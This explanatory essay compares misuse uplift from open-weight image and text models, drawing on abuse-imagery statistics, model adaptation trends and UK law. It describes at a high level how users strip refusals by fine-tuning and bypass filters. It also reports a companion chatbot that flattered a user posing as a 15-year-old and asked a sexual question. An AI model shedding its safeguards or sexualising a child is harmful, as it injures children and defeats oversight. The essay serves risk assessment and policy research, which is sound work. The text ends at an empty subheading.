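# Why open image models clearly increased misuse while open text models showed little effect

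## What misuse uplift is and what it is measured against

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed service is a model that people can use only through its provider, who can filter and log their requests and cut off their access. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, was one of the first open-weight models that let the general public generate images from text. Meta's text model LLaMA followed in March 2023. Meta intended the weights for researchers who accepted a licence, but they soon leaked.

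People misused open image models almost at once to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. There was much less evidence for claims that open text models would help with biological or computer attacks. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post introducing an early policy brief, described open models as having produced "vast amounts" of abusive imagery and the evidence on biosecurity and cybersecurity as "overstated". Explaining that difference requires measuring how much a model adds to what people could do anyway, and the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with.

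### Why a downloaded model does not keep its safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters harmful content, or keeps the model from having a harmful ability. The provider runs the safeguards on a closed service, but users decide whether to run them on a model they download.

A filter is usually a separate program that checks a request or a picture before passing it on, so whoever controls the computer can choose not to run it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that users easily got round the filters against sexual images that Stability AI put on Stable Diffusion. Refusals are part of the model's weights, because the developer trained the model on examples to produce them. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further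 on a small set of examples.

The developer cannot take the model back either, because existing copies keep working and users can share them even after the developer stops offering the download. Nor can it see what people do with copies on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. Leaving harmful material out of the training data seems to withstand fine-tuning better, since there is no hidden ability to restore, though the report still calls the protective techniques for open-weight models immature.

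Users also trick closed models into answering requests they should refuse, and some providers sell fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals much as it does in open models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. The fair comparison is between closed models, whose safeguards sometimes fail, and open models, whose safeguards a determined user can remove.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

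Misuse uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful aim with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and other models already allow. Both are differences, so both must be measured against a baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting definitions of uplift. One covers any gain in human performance from AI, another covers only help to bad actors, and OpenAI has applied the word to improvements from one model version to the next.

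The measured uplift of a model depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a hundred people who cannot draw each want a birthday card showing their own dog in a spacesuit, and 90 of them manage it with a new open image model (the figures here are invented). With web search alone, 2 manage it by finding a picture of a dog that looks enough like theirs. With an ordinary photo editor 20 manage it, with last year's open model 85, and with a closed image service 88. It is then correct to say that the new model's uplift is 88 percentage points over web search, 70 over the photo editor, 5 over last year's open model, and 2 over the closed service.

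Now suppose the same people want the dog in their football club's shirt, and the closed service won't draw club badges. The open model is only as good as before, but the uplift from open models rises from 2 points to 70, because anyone without one now has to use the photo editor.

Developers also have to choose a baseline when they assess a model's risks. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the company's planned open-weight release with open and closed models that were already available. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the new model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of troubleshooting and biological tacit knowledge (skill that people learn through practice, not from written instructions). Other leading open models did about as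 well. Against these existing models, the release added almost nothing. But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a comparison with a novice using a search engine might have shown a much larger gain.

Comparing each release only with the last one can hide a large total increase in risk. In the dog example, a string of open models, each five points better than its predecessor, would look harmless every year while the gap over the photo editor kept growing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this pattern for AI developers, where each model can appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks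 refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They doubt that a company can judge a rival's safeguards well enough to make this comparison properly.

The sensible baseline for measuring the effect of openness itself is the best tool people would have had without open-weight models. This is sometimes a closed service and sometimes, where the closed service refuses, a photo editor or a search engine.

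### A formula for added harm

The pieces fit into one line:

**added harm = A × (p1 − p0) × h**

Here A is the number of attempts, p0 is the chance of success with the best alternative, p1 is the chance of success with the open model, and h is the harm from each success. The formula simplifies ordinary risk modelling. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end and how much harm results. For a given type of attack, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They first do this for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how AI changes each number.

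Two invented cases show why no single term determines the added harm. In the first, 100,000 people a year try something, an open model raises their success rate from 20 to 70 per cent, and each success causes one unit of harm. The model adds 50,000 units of harm a year. In the second, ten people a year try something far worse. The model raises each person's chance of success from zero to 1 per cent, and each success causes a million units of harm. The model adds an average of 100,000 units a year, although in about nine years out of ten no one succeeds.

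The formula holds A and h fixed, but real models may change both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (bigger or better-defended victims). A fuller formula would take the whole product with the model and subtract the whole product without it. With images, for example, a skilled Photoshop user could fake a nude long before Stable Diffusion, so p1 − p0 is close to zero for that person. But a tool that takes a minute instead of an evening will lead to many more attempts, so the short formula understates the added harm.

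The formula also uses a difference, while some researchers prefer a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide performance with AI by performance without it, which allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. But a fivefold ratio can mean a rise in success rate from 10 to 50 per cent or from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and the first adds a hundred times as many successes per attempt. If the person had no chance of success without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag for a new capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute numbers by pointing out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

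### Uplift and evidence of uplift

The gap between p1 and p0 can be real even if no study has found it. Suppose a model lets one novice in a hundred succeed at something that none could do before. A trial that gives the model to 20 novices has an 82 per cent chance of producing no successes. With 100 novices, the chance is still 37 per cent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests a group of at least 100 as a starting point for effects of about this size, but it is usually hard to recruit that many people for weeks of laboratory work.

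A finding of "no significant difference" is weak unless the study was large enough to detect a difference that would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance the smallest effect worth worrying about, recruit enough people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, and, if they find no significant difference, test whether the data rule out an effect that large. They set this standard because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. Even a well-run trial covers only the model, people and task it tested, and models change before trials finish.

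The opposite error is also possible, because a count of abusive images measures how much harm people did with a tool but not how much they would have done without it. In 2020, a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder methods than today's image generators. The growth in abusive imagery after Stable Diffusion therefore has to be compared with a baseline, as the results of a laboratory trial do.

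Part of the contrast between image and text models could come from how easily evidence of misuse builds up. Abusive images accumulate on forums and in police files, where people can count them, while a small rise in the chance of a rare attack may leave no trace for years.

### The first side-by-side comparison

Kapoor and colleagues were the first to compare the two kinds of misuse in a common framework, which has six steps adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then sets out the evidence that open models add to that risk, how easily society could defend against the added risk, and which assumptions the analysis rests on.

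They applied the scheme to automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find security flaws in other software, and to digitally altered NCII.

| Step | Automated vulnerability detection | Digitally altered NCII |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
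| Existing risk | Attackers already have fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs until it fails) and free testing kits | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already served this purpose |
| Existing defences | Layered security; defenders search for flaws and patch them; firms pay outsiders to report bugs | Platforms can take images down, but the software for making them has already spread widely |
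| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images within two years, many of specific people, made by non-experts, with documented victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models | The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall them; action against specially adapted models and against distribution is feasible |
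| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools, and the balance between attack and defence does not shift dramatically | Models already released stay in use, and small or encrypted platforms escape moderation |
| Marginal risk, as judged in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The fourth row accounts for most of the difference, partly because of what closed services can refuse. A closed image service can refuse to make a nude of a real person, because hardly any such request is innocent. A closed text service can't as easily refuse to find the flaw in a piece of code, because careful programmers ask for that every day. Kapoor and colleagues gave the same flawed code to ChatGPT, a closed service, and to Llama 2, an open-weight model. Both found the problem, so p0 in the formula was already about as high as p1.

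The paper calls both of its analyses preliminary. It also graded one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse, and only the CSAM study, by Thiel and colleagues at Stanford in 2023, dealt fully with all six steps. The NCII study identified the threat clearly but gave only partial evidence of marginal risk, because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop. A study of pandemic pathogens earned full marks for naming the threat, partial marks for existing defences and nothing for the other four steps. Those grades mean that the study had not shown a marginal risk, not that anyone had looked for one and found none. The paper's "low" verdict on vulnerability detection is therefore a stronger conclusion than any it reaches on biology.

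The "low" verdict is also narrow and old. It covers finding flaws but not writing malware, which Kapoor and colleagues say needs its own analysis, and it depends on the sixth row's assumption about attack and defence. The scheme does not weigh benefits against risks, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. Evaluations also lag behind the scheme. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

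### Four proposed features

Four features might explain why the results in the image column are so different, and each relates to a term in the formula.

- **The output is the harm.** A fake nude injures the person it shows as soon as someone makes or shares it, whereas a text model's answer does harm only if somebody goes on to act on it, so fewer steps can fail and pull p1 down.
- **Nothing physical stands in the way.** Making an image takes no laboratory, no materials and no practised hands, so p1 can come close to 1 even for a beginner.
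- **Many people want it.** The number of people who would make sexual images of others is far larger than the number who would attempt a biological attack, which makes A large.
- **Closed services refused.** Providers of closed image models blocked such requests, which kept p0 low for anyone who could not use the older tools.

Abusive imagery and biological weapons differ in all four features, so comparing them cannot show which feature explains the difference in misuse. Vulnerability detection is a more useful comparison because it needs no laboratory, yet its output harms nobody until someone uses it.

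## How abusive imagery changed after open image and video models

### What people could make before 2022

Before Stable Diffusion, people could fake sexual images with Photoshop or with the face-swapping and "nudification" software that spread from 2017, much of it written by online communities that made synthetic pornography. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and puts the turning point in 2022, but the Telegram bot of 2020 already needed only a photograph from its user. So for a fake nude of a woman, the best alternative to an open image model was already fairly good, and p0 in the formula was well above zero.

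The older tools were also slow or hard to use, inconsistently realistic and inflexible, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Software like the bot's made only one kind of change to a photograph. Programs that turned a written description into a picture existed by 2021, but they took technical skill and the results looked artificial.

The gap was widest for images of children. Before AI, synthetic CSAM was mostly unrealistic, such as anime-style drawings, according to *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Realistic material nearly always consisted of photographs of real abuse.

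Stable Diffusion changed this in steps. At first people mostly used it to fake images of celebrities. Within months hobbyists had released add-on software that could depict anyone who had a few photographs online, versions of the model adapted for pornography, and simple interfaces for people with no technical skill. Kamachee and colleagues quote a finding by the online-safety firm ActiveFence that the number of discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. This is one of the few figures that covers the periods before and after the release. The two best-known counts of AI-generated CSAM, one British and one American, both start in early 2023, so neither has a baseline from before the release.

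### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The British count comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity whose analysts have legal permission to search for CSAM online and get it taken down. They count AI-generated images and videos that are realistic enough for UK law to treat them as photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives combined totals for 2024 and 2025, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives the number of still images for 2025. Subtraction gives the 2024 figures for stills and for the total.

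| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | down 34% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | up 14% |

Depending on the measure, the change over these two years was a modest rise, a steep rise, an enormous rise or a fall. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14 per cent rise, while The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) emphasises the increase in videos. The 26,385 per cent rise in videos is large mainly because the 2024 count was tiny, so the 2025 count of 3,443 is more informative.

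IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The average report held about 36 AI-generated items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few large collections can change a year's total substantially. The number of still images later rose again. In October 2026, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025, slightly below the 4,586 on IWF's own annual page.

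The count of stills fell from about 7,000 in a year to about 4,600 in 2025, then rose to 6,300 in six months. Offenders are unlikely to have made a third fewer images in 2025, when the tools were improving, and then started making more again. Some of the dip may be a move from stills to video, which IWF's analysts say they noticed but do not record. The rest is probably chance in which images the analysts found.

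AI-generated material is also a small share of what IWF handles. It made up 1 per cent of the 449,298 criminal images that analysts recorded in 2025, and the 491 reports of it were 0.16 per cent of all confirmed reports that year, which The Star puts at 312,030.

Those shares are probably too low. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that analysts log an item as AI-generated only when its source or its metadata (the hidden information stored with a file) indicates this, so they count a convincing fake with no label as a photograph. Analysts also cannot see what people keep on their own computers or share over encrypted networks. As fakes become more convincing, more of them are counted as photographs, so the series may understate growth most when the tools improve fastest.

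One other IWF series does not depend on where analysts search, because it comes from Report Remove, a helpline through which British under-18s can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) reports that faked or manipulated images passed the 2025 total by the end of June 2026. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives the figures as 420 reports in six months and 397 in all of 2025, so the rate roughly doubled. But the figures include images edited without AI, and they would also rise if more children heard about the service.

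### What the CyberTipline figures measure

The American count is far larger, but most of it turned out to be something other than AI-generated images. US companies report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), on a form that has a box marked "Generative AI". NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If each report meant an AI-generated image, that would be a three-hundredfold rise in two years.

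In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. Six months later Bloomberg learned that Amazon had been checking data it had gathered for training AI models against a database of known abuse images and reporting every match. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It also said it had set the check to flag too much, so a high share of the matches were false.

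Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that this meant at least 78 per cent of the half-year's "AI" reports involved no AI-generated CSAM. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn had interviewed NCMEC and the companies about the box and found that companies ticked it for very different things. NCMEC replied that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor the digital fingerprint that had produced the match.

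By the end of 2025, Amazon had filed 1.1 million reports, and NCMEC says none contained information anyone could act on.

| What the 2025 report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no usable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request | over 30,000 |
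| Users putting a CSAM file through an AI tool without a written request | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chatbots | over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to say what kind | over 133,000 |

The rows below Amazon's add up to about 330,000 reports, but 400,000 should remain after subtracting Amazon's from the total. Rounding in the two large totals could account for the difference. Only the 7,000 reports clearly concern people who had made or held AI-generated CSAM. The 30,000 are attempts, and NCMEC does not say how many succeeded. The 145,000 mostly concern existing abuse files that someone put into an AI tool. Doing so is a serious crime, but these reports don't show how many new images the tools produced.

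The earlier figures may have the same flaw. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 CyberTipline reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If it ticked the box on those too, nearly half of that year's 67,000 reports would need to be excluded.

A bigger problem with using these numbers to judge open models is that companies file most of the reports, and they can only report what passes through their own systems. OpenAI, whose image tools are closed, was the second-largest source in the first half of 2025, with 75,000 reports. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home generates no report unless the pictures later turn up on a platform that checks for them. The CyberTipline therefore mostly records misuse of services that can detect it.

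Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the files had labelled just over 11,000 of them that way. The staff count covers only files that reached NCMEC, but a person had judged whether they were AI-generated.

### What ties the rise to open models

By 2024 NTIA, a US government agency, had concluded that open models increased the marginal risk of CSAM and NCII over both closed models and older technology, using the definition of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues. It reasoned that open models let people make realistic images quickly and without limit, faster than platforms and police could deal with them. It said that open models generate "most" such content but gave no share, and acknowledged that precise estimates were hard to produce. It also noted that the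 fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

The NTIA report was meant to assess models with more than ten billion parameters, but no open image model was that big. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has 860 million. The report's strongest evidence of harm came from much smaller models, and NTIA had to extrapolate from them.

IWF likewise calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" for AI-generated CSAM, because the models run on a person's own machine with no moderation. It also reports that some forums tell members to avoid cloud services for fear of being traced. This evidence comes from dark-web forums, so it does not cover teenagers who put a classmate's photograph into a nudify app (a service that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude). Those teenagers may still be using an open model without knowing it, since Kamachee and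 colleagues find that adapted open models power many such apps.

The most direct evidence is the models that offenders have adapted. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 of them available to download on one dark-web forum, some trained to reproduce the faces of identified abuse victims or child actors. Offenders can make and share such models freely because the original weights are public. They could not do this with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released four months before Stable Diffusion came out, because OpenAI kept its weights private.

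Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure which open video models people use for sexual content. They studied the ten families of general-purpose open video models with over 10,000 monthly downloads in October 2025 on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. They checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups but could count mentions of the models on few of them, so they settled on three general and three sexual forums on Reddit, the model-sharing site Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models. For each model, they compared its share of the sexual material with its share of everything else.

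Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion (46 per cent) and Alibaba's Wan 2.x (40 per cent) together made up about 86 per cent of the search hits on the sexual Reddit forums. On the general forums, their shares were 24 and 16 per cent. Among adapted models on Civitai and its archive, Wan accounted for 62 per cent of the sexual ones and 41 per cent of the others.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, like these two families, are disproportionately popular for sexual content. The evidence for HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video is thin, because each has a higher share of sexual material on only one of the three measures and a lower share on the other two. Only Wan has a higher share on all three, and the difference for videos on Civitai is small (94 against 91 per cent).

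The survey also relies on a proxy. Searching for NCII directly raises legal and ethical problems, so Kamachee and colleagues counted all sexual content and assumed that the same models are used for both. That assumption seems reasonable for photorealistic models. Search hits are also a rough measure. A model that has been out for two years has had longer to collect mentions, which may help explain Stable Video Diffusion's high share, and a short search term like "Wan" can match unrelated posts.

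Because the survey began with ten open models, it can rank them but gives little evidence of how much people use closed ones. Kamachee and colleagues also checked one closed model, xAI's Grok Imagine, whose developer deliberately allows sexual video. Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7 per cent of the discussion on the sexual forums but was relatively more popular on the general ones.

Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion is better evidence about cause, because Stability AI released the weights of all three. The company trained the 1.x versions on web images that included pornography. For version 2.0, in November 2022, it filtered out adult content. The researchers infer that it resumed including adult content for SDXL in July 2023. Searches for sexual images on Civitai returned at least 179,345 hits for 1.x, 128 for 2.x and more than 300,000 for SDXL.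 Open weights led to very few sexual images when the model lacked the ability to make them.

The drop from 179,345 to 128 overstates the filter's effect, mostly because hardly anyone built on version 2.x for any purpose. For every 100 non-sexual adapted models on Civitai, there were 49 sexual ones for version 1.x and 20 for 2.x, which is still a large drop but a far smaller one. Some users said they left because version 2.x could not make sexual images, and others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design may also have mattered.

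### Video in 2025 as a second test

If capable open models set off this kind of misuse, the same should happen with video once open video models are good enough. IWF expected this. In July 2024 it reported its first fully synthetic abuse videos, which flickered and moved jerkily, and warned that the technology would improve fast. Until then, the AI videos its analysts saw had been face swaps that put a known victim's face on an adult performer.

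The rise in AI-generated abuse videos fits the timing of open video model releases. IWF found two such videos in the first half of 2024 and 11 in the second. The Japan Times (2025) reported 1,286 for the first half of 2025, which leaves 2,157 for the rest of that year. Tencent released HunyuanVideo in December 2024, and Alibaba released Wan in early 2025. IWF's analysts say that several open video models of 2025 immediately became popular with offenders, but IWF claims only that the models "may also have contributed" to the rise.

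A change in where analysts searched is a weaker explanation for the jump in videos than for the rise in stills. Analysts found nearly 7,000 AI-generated stills in 2024, so they would probably have noticed thousands of videos if offenders had been sharing them in the same places. Closed video models also don't explain the timing well, since OpenAI showed its closed model Sora in early 2024, a year before the jump.

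Open weights alone did not produce the surge in abusive AI videos, which came when open models could make longer and more convincing scenes. Stable Video Diffusion had been available to download since late 2023, but it made clips of only a few seconds, and IWF found only 13 videos in all of 2024. Images followed a similar pattern, as cruder generators had circulated for years before Stable Diffusion.

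Video is a useful second case, but it is not independent of the image case. The forums, the sharing sites and the habit of adapting models were in place by 2025, so the new video models reached people who already knew how to misuse them. Without those communities, misuse might have grown more slowly.

Some of the new video also replaced stills. IWF counted 3,430 more videos in 2025 than in 2024 and 2,408 fewer stills, so the total number of items rose much less than the number of videos. But analysts put 65 per cent of the AI-generated videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 per cent of the other criminal videos they saw that year.

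Few of the video models' developers seem to have prepared for this. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and wrote to all ten developers. Only two described filtering sexual material from the training data, and none mentioned testing what their model could do after harmful fine-tuning. One of the two was Alibaba, whose Wan model was the most consistently popular for sexual content, so its filter can't have done much to prevent that use.

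### How large the uplift was

The uplift is easiest to establish for material that older tools could barely produce. In early 2024, hardly anyone could make a realistic synthetic video of child abuse, and face swaps required an existing video. For such videos p0 was close to zero, and thousands of examples are enough to show that p1 is not. The same reasoning applies to models trained on particular victims. NCMEC reports that more than 275 children were identified in 2024 and 2025 as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM, often at the hands of people they knew, though it does not say which tools the offenders used.

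The effect of open models on fake nudes of adults is harder to determine, because people with no skill could already make them with the Telegram bot in 2020. Open image models made the images more realistic, let users choose any scene, and probably brought in many more users, but nobody has measured how many of those users would otherwise have used the older software.

The total is very uncertain. IWF found 8,029 items in 2025, and NCMEC's staff classed 158,000 files as AI-generated over three years. A study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL, which IWF cites, estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. These figures count different things (items that analysts found, files that companies passed on, and children who said it had happened to them), so averaging them would not mean much. None of them separates open models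 from closed ones or subtracts what people would have made with older tools.

The first of those gaps looks fixable. IWF notes that AI-generated files sometimes still carry the names of the models and add-ons that produced them. By publishing a tally of those names, a hotline could directly show what share of the files came from open models, at least among offenders who do not strip the metadata.

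## When the output itself is the harm

### The steps that remain

After an image model produces a fake nude of a user's classmate, the user has to do no more than send it to someone to cause harm. A scam email from a text model causes harm only if it reaches someone who believes it and pays. The steps to harm are the acts, by the user or anyone else, that must succeed between the model's output and the harm. Saying that the output is the harm means there are no such steps, or almost none.

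The count starts when the output exists, so it leaves out the user's earlier work, such as installing the software or discarding bad pictures. It includes acts by the victim, since a scam fails if the target deletes the email.

In the formula for added harm, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance has two parts: m, the chance of getting a usable output, and s, the chance that all the remaining steps then succeed. If the model helps only with the output, then

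**p1 − p0 = (m1 − m0) × s**

Suppose a model raises the chance of a usable output from 20 to 90 per cent (the figures are invented). If no steps remain, s is 1 and the uplift is 70 percentage points. If four steps remain and each works half the time, s is 1/16 and the uplift is about 4 points. If three steps remain and each works 95 per cent of the time, the uplift is still about 60 points. The number of steps is only a rough guide to s, because several easy steps can protect people less than one hard step. The number also depends on how the steps are divided, since "believing the email" could be one step or three. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, might raise s as well as m.

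This definition makes two of the four proposed features overlap. If no steps remain after the output, no laboratory work remains either, so a fake nude also meets the condition that there is no physical obstacle. Separating the two features requires a case where the harm needs further steps but no physical ones, such as a scam.

### Dangerous or illegal outputs

Information can be dangerous without being harmful in itself. In February 2024 IWF downloaded a text-only manual, more than 210 pages long, on extorting sexual images from children. The manual is vile, but it injures nobody until a reader approaches a child. Even so, British law makes it a crime to possess advice on sexually abusing children. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet on the new law of that name, explains that Parliament has extended this offence to guides for making AI-generated abuse images,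 which the original wording did not cover.

The law on an output can change while the harm it does stays the same. Making a fake nude of an adult without consent became an offence under English law on 6 February 2026, the date set by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), but a fake made the day before did the person in it no less harm.

The law can also reach further back than the image. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing", including a program, that someone has made or adapted for creating child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, though the section had not come into force by August 2026. An adapted model is one step further from injury than a picture, since somebody still has to run it. (Training it on images of a known victim may already wrong that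 victim.)

### Some hard cases

The table applies the definition to outputs that are harder to place than a shared fake nude.

| Output | What still has to happen | What makes the case hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated abuse image of a real child | Nothing, or one act of sharing | People disagree about whether the injury begins with the file or with its first viewer |
| Fabricated abuse image of an invented child | Someone must act because of it, for example by showing it to a child to groom them | The picture shows no real person |
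| Intimate fake of an adult, never shared | Nothing, if making it already wrongs the person; otherwise a leak or discovery | The person may never know |
| Chatbot that acts out child abuse in text with an adult | The user must go on to harm a child | No real child takes part |
| The same chatbot talking to a child | Nothing | The reader is the victim |
| Scam message | It must arrive, deceive someone and get them to pay | Each message is nearly free, so the sender can fail thousands of times |
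| Malicious code | Someone must get it onto a system, where it must run and get past the defences | Software can carry out some of the steps |
| Laboratory protocol | Someone must obtain materials, do the work successfully and expose people | The remaining steps need skill and equipment |

Scam messages can do a great deal of harm even though several steps separate each message from the harm. If one recipient in 10,000 pays, a million messages produce a hundred victims. The steps reduce the harm from each output, but they don't limit the total when people can easily repeat the attempt. Uplift for scams is probably limited instead because swindlers could already write convincing letters.

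### Two imaginary models

Images often need few further steps to cause harm and text usually needs many, so the effect of these steps on misuse can be mistaken for an effect of the medium. Two imaginary models help separate these effects.

Suppose a company releases the weights of an image model that draws excellent technical diagrams and nothing else, and a user gets it to map a firm's computer network with the weak points marked. The output is an image, but it hurts nobody until someone with the right skills breaks in, and by then the firm may have fixed the weak points. Researchers who looked for this model's victims would find few, and they would have trouble showing that the break-in would have failed without the diagram.

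Suppose an open text model could take anyone's name and write a paragraph about them so cruel that reading it would cause them lasting psychological injury. The user would only have to send it to that person in a message, which takes no skill and no equipment beyond a phone. Victims would turn up within weeks, quite possibly in the same schools where pupils now use nudify apps on each other.

In each case, harm varies with the number of steps, not the medium. This doesn't prove that the number of steps explains what happened with real models, because the second example also depends on there being many spiteful users.

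### Text that is itself abusive

Some real chatbots come close to the second imaginary model. IWF describes companion chatbots, which play a friend or romantic partner, and reports that one tester posed as a 15-year-old girl on the service Character.AI. The chatbot flattered the tester and asked a sexual question. If the user really is a child, such a conversation resembles grooming and is harmful even if nobody else acts on the text.

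IWF's analysts have also found chatbots modelled as children that invite users to act out abuse. An adult who uses one harms no real child during the conversation. The worry, as with an image of an invented child, is that the conversation makes abuse seem normal or encourages the user to go further.

Parliament has acted without proof of those later effects. According to *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, the Act creates an offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content.

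Abusive chatbots are therefore an exception to any simple claim that open text models have done little harm, but the size of the exception is unknown. IWF's remit covers visual material, so its annual totals leave out these conversations. In one two-month period in 2025, its analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM from a single chatbot site, but those reports concerned pictures displayed beside the chatbots. The law did not allow IWF to test whether the chatbots had made the pictures. IWF also does not say whether such services run on open-weight models, so these cases show that text itself can be the harm, but not how much open weights add to it.

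### Whether harm begins at creation or at sharing

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI-generated abuse images do harm even when nobody abused a child to make them. It lists seven kinds of harm, which differ a good deal in how many steps lie between the image and the harm.

- Depicting real children is the closest to harm at creation, and so is the use of these tools by teenagers against their classmates.
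- Grooming and extortion need an offender to contact a child and use the image, or at least threaten to.
- The extra burden on police begins when the file reaches an investigator, who may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist.
- Commercial exploitation needs buyers.
- The last two, normalising abuse and drawing people into offending, depend on what the viewer does later.

Two separate arguments apply to an image of a real person that nobody has shared, and one concerns risk. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that the tools turn what might have stayed a private fantasy about a classmate into a file that can leak or be passed on. This is a good reason to forbid making the file, but on this argument the person is harmed only if the file gets out.

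The other argument applies even if the image never leaks. Someone who secretly films a neighbour undressing has wronged the neighbour, even if nobody else ever sees the film. A fake is a weaker case because the maker has not seen the person's actual body, but the maker has still used that person's likeness sexually without consent. Testimony from victims can't settle whether an unshared fake wrongs someone, since people can only describe fakes they have found out about. A girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her when she was 14 said, in words that IWF quotes, that they brought "the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo would have", but other pupils had seen them by then.

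#### Images of invented children

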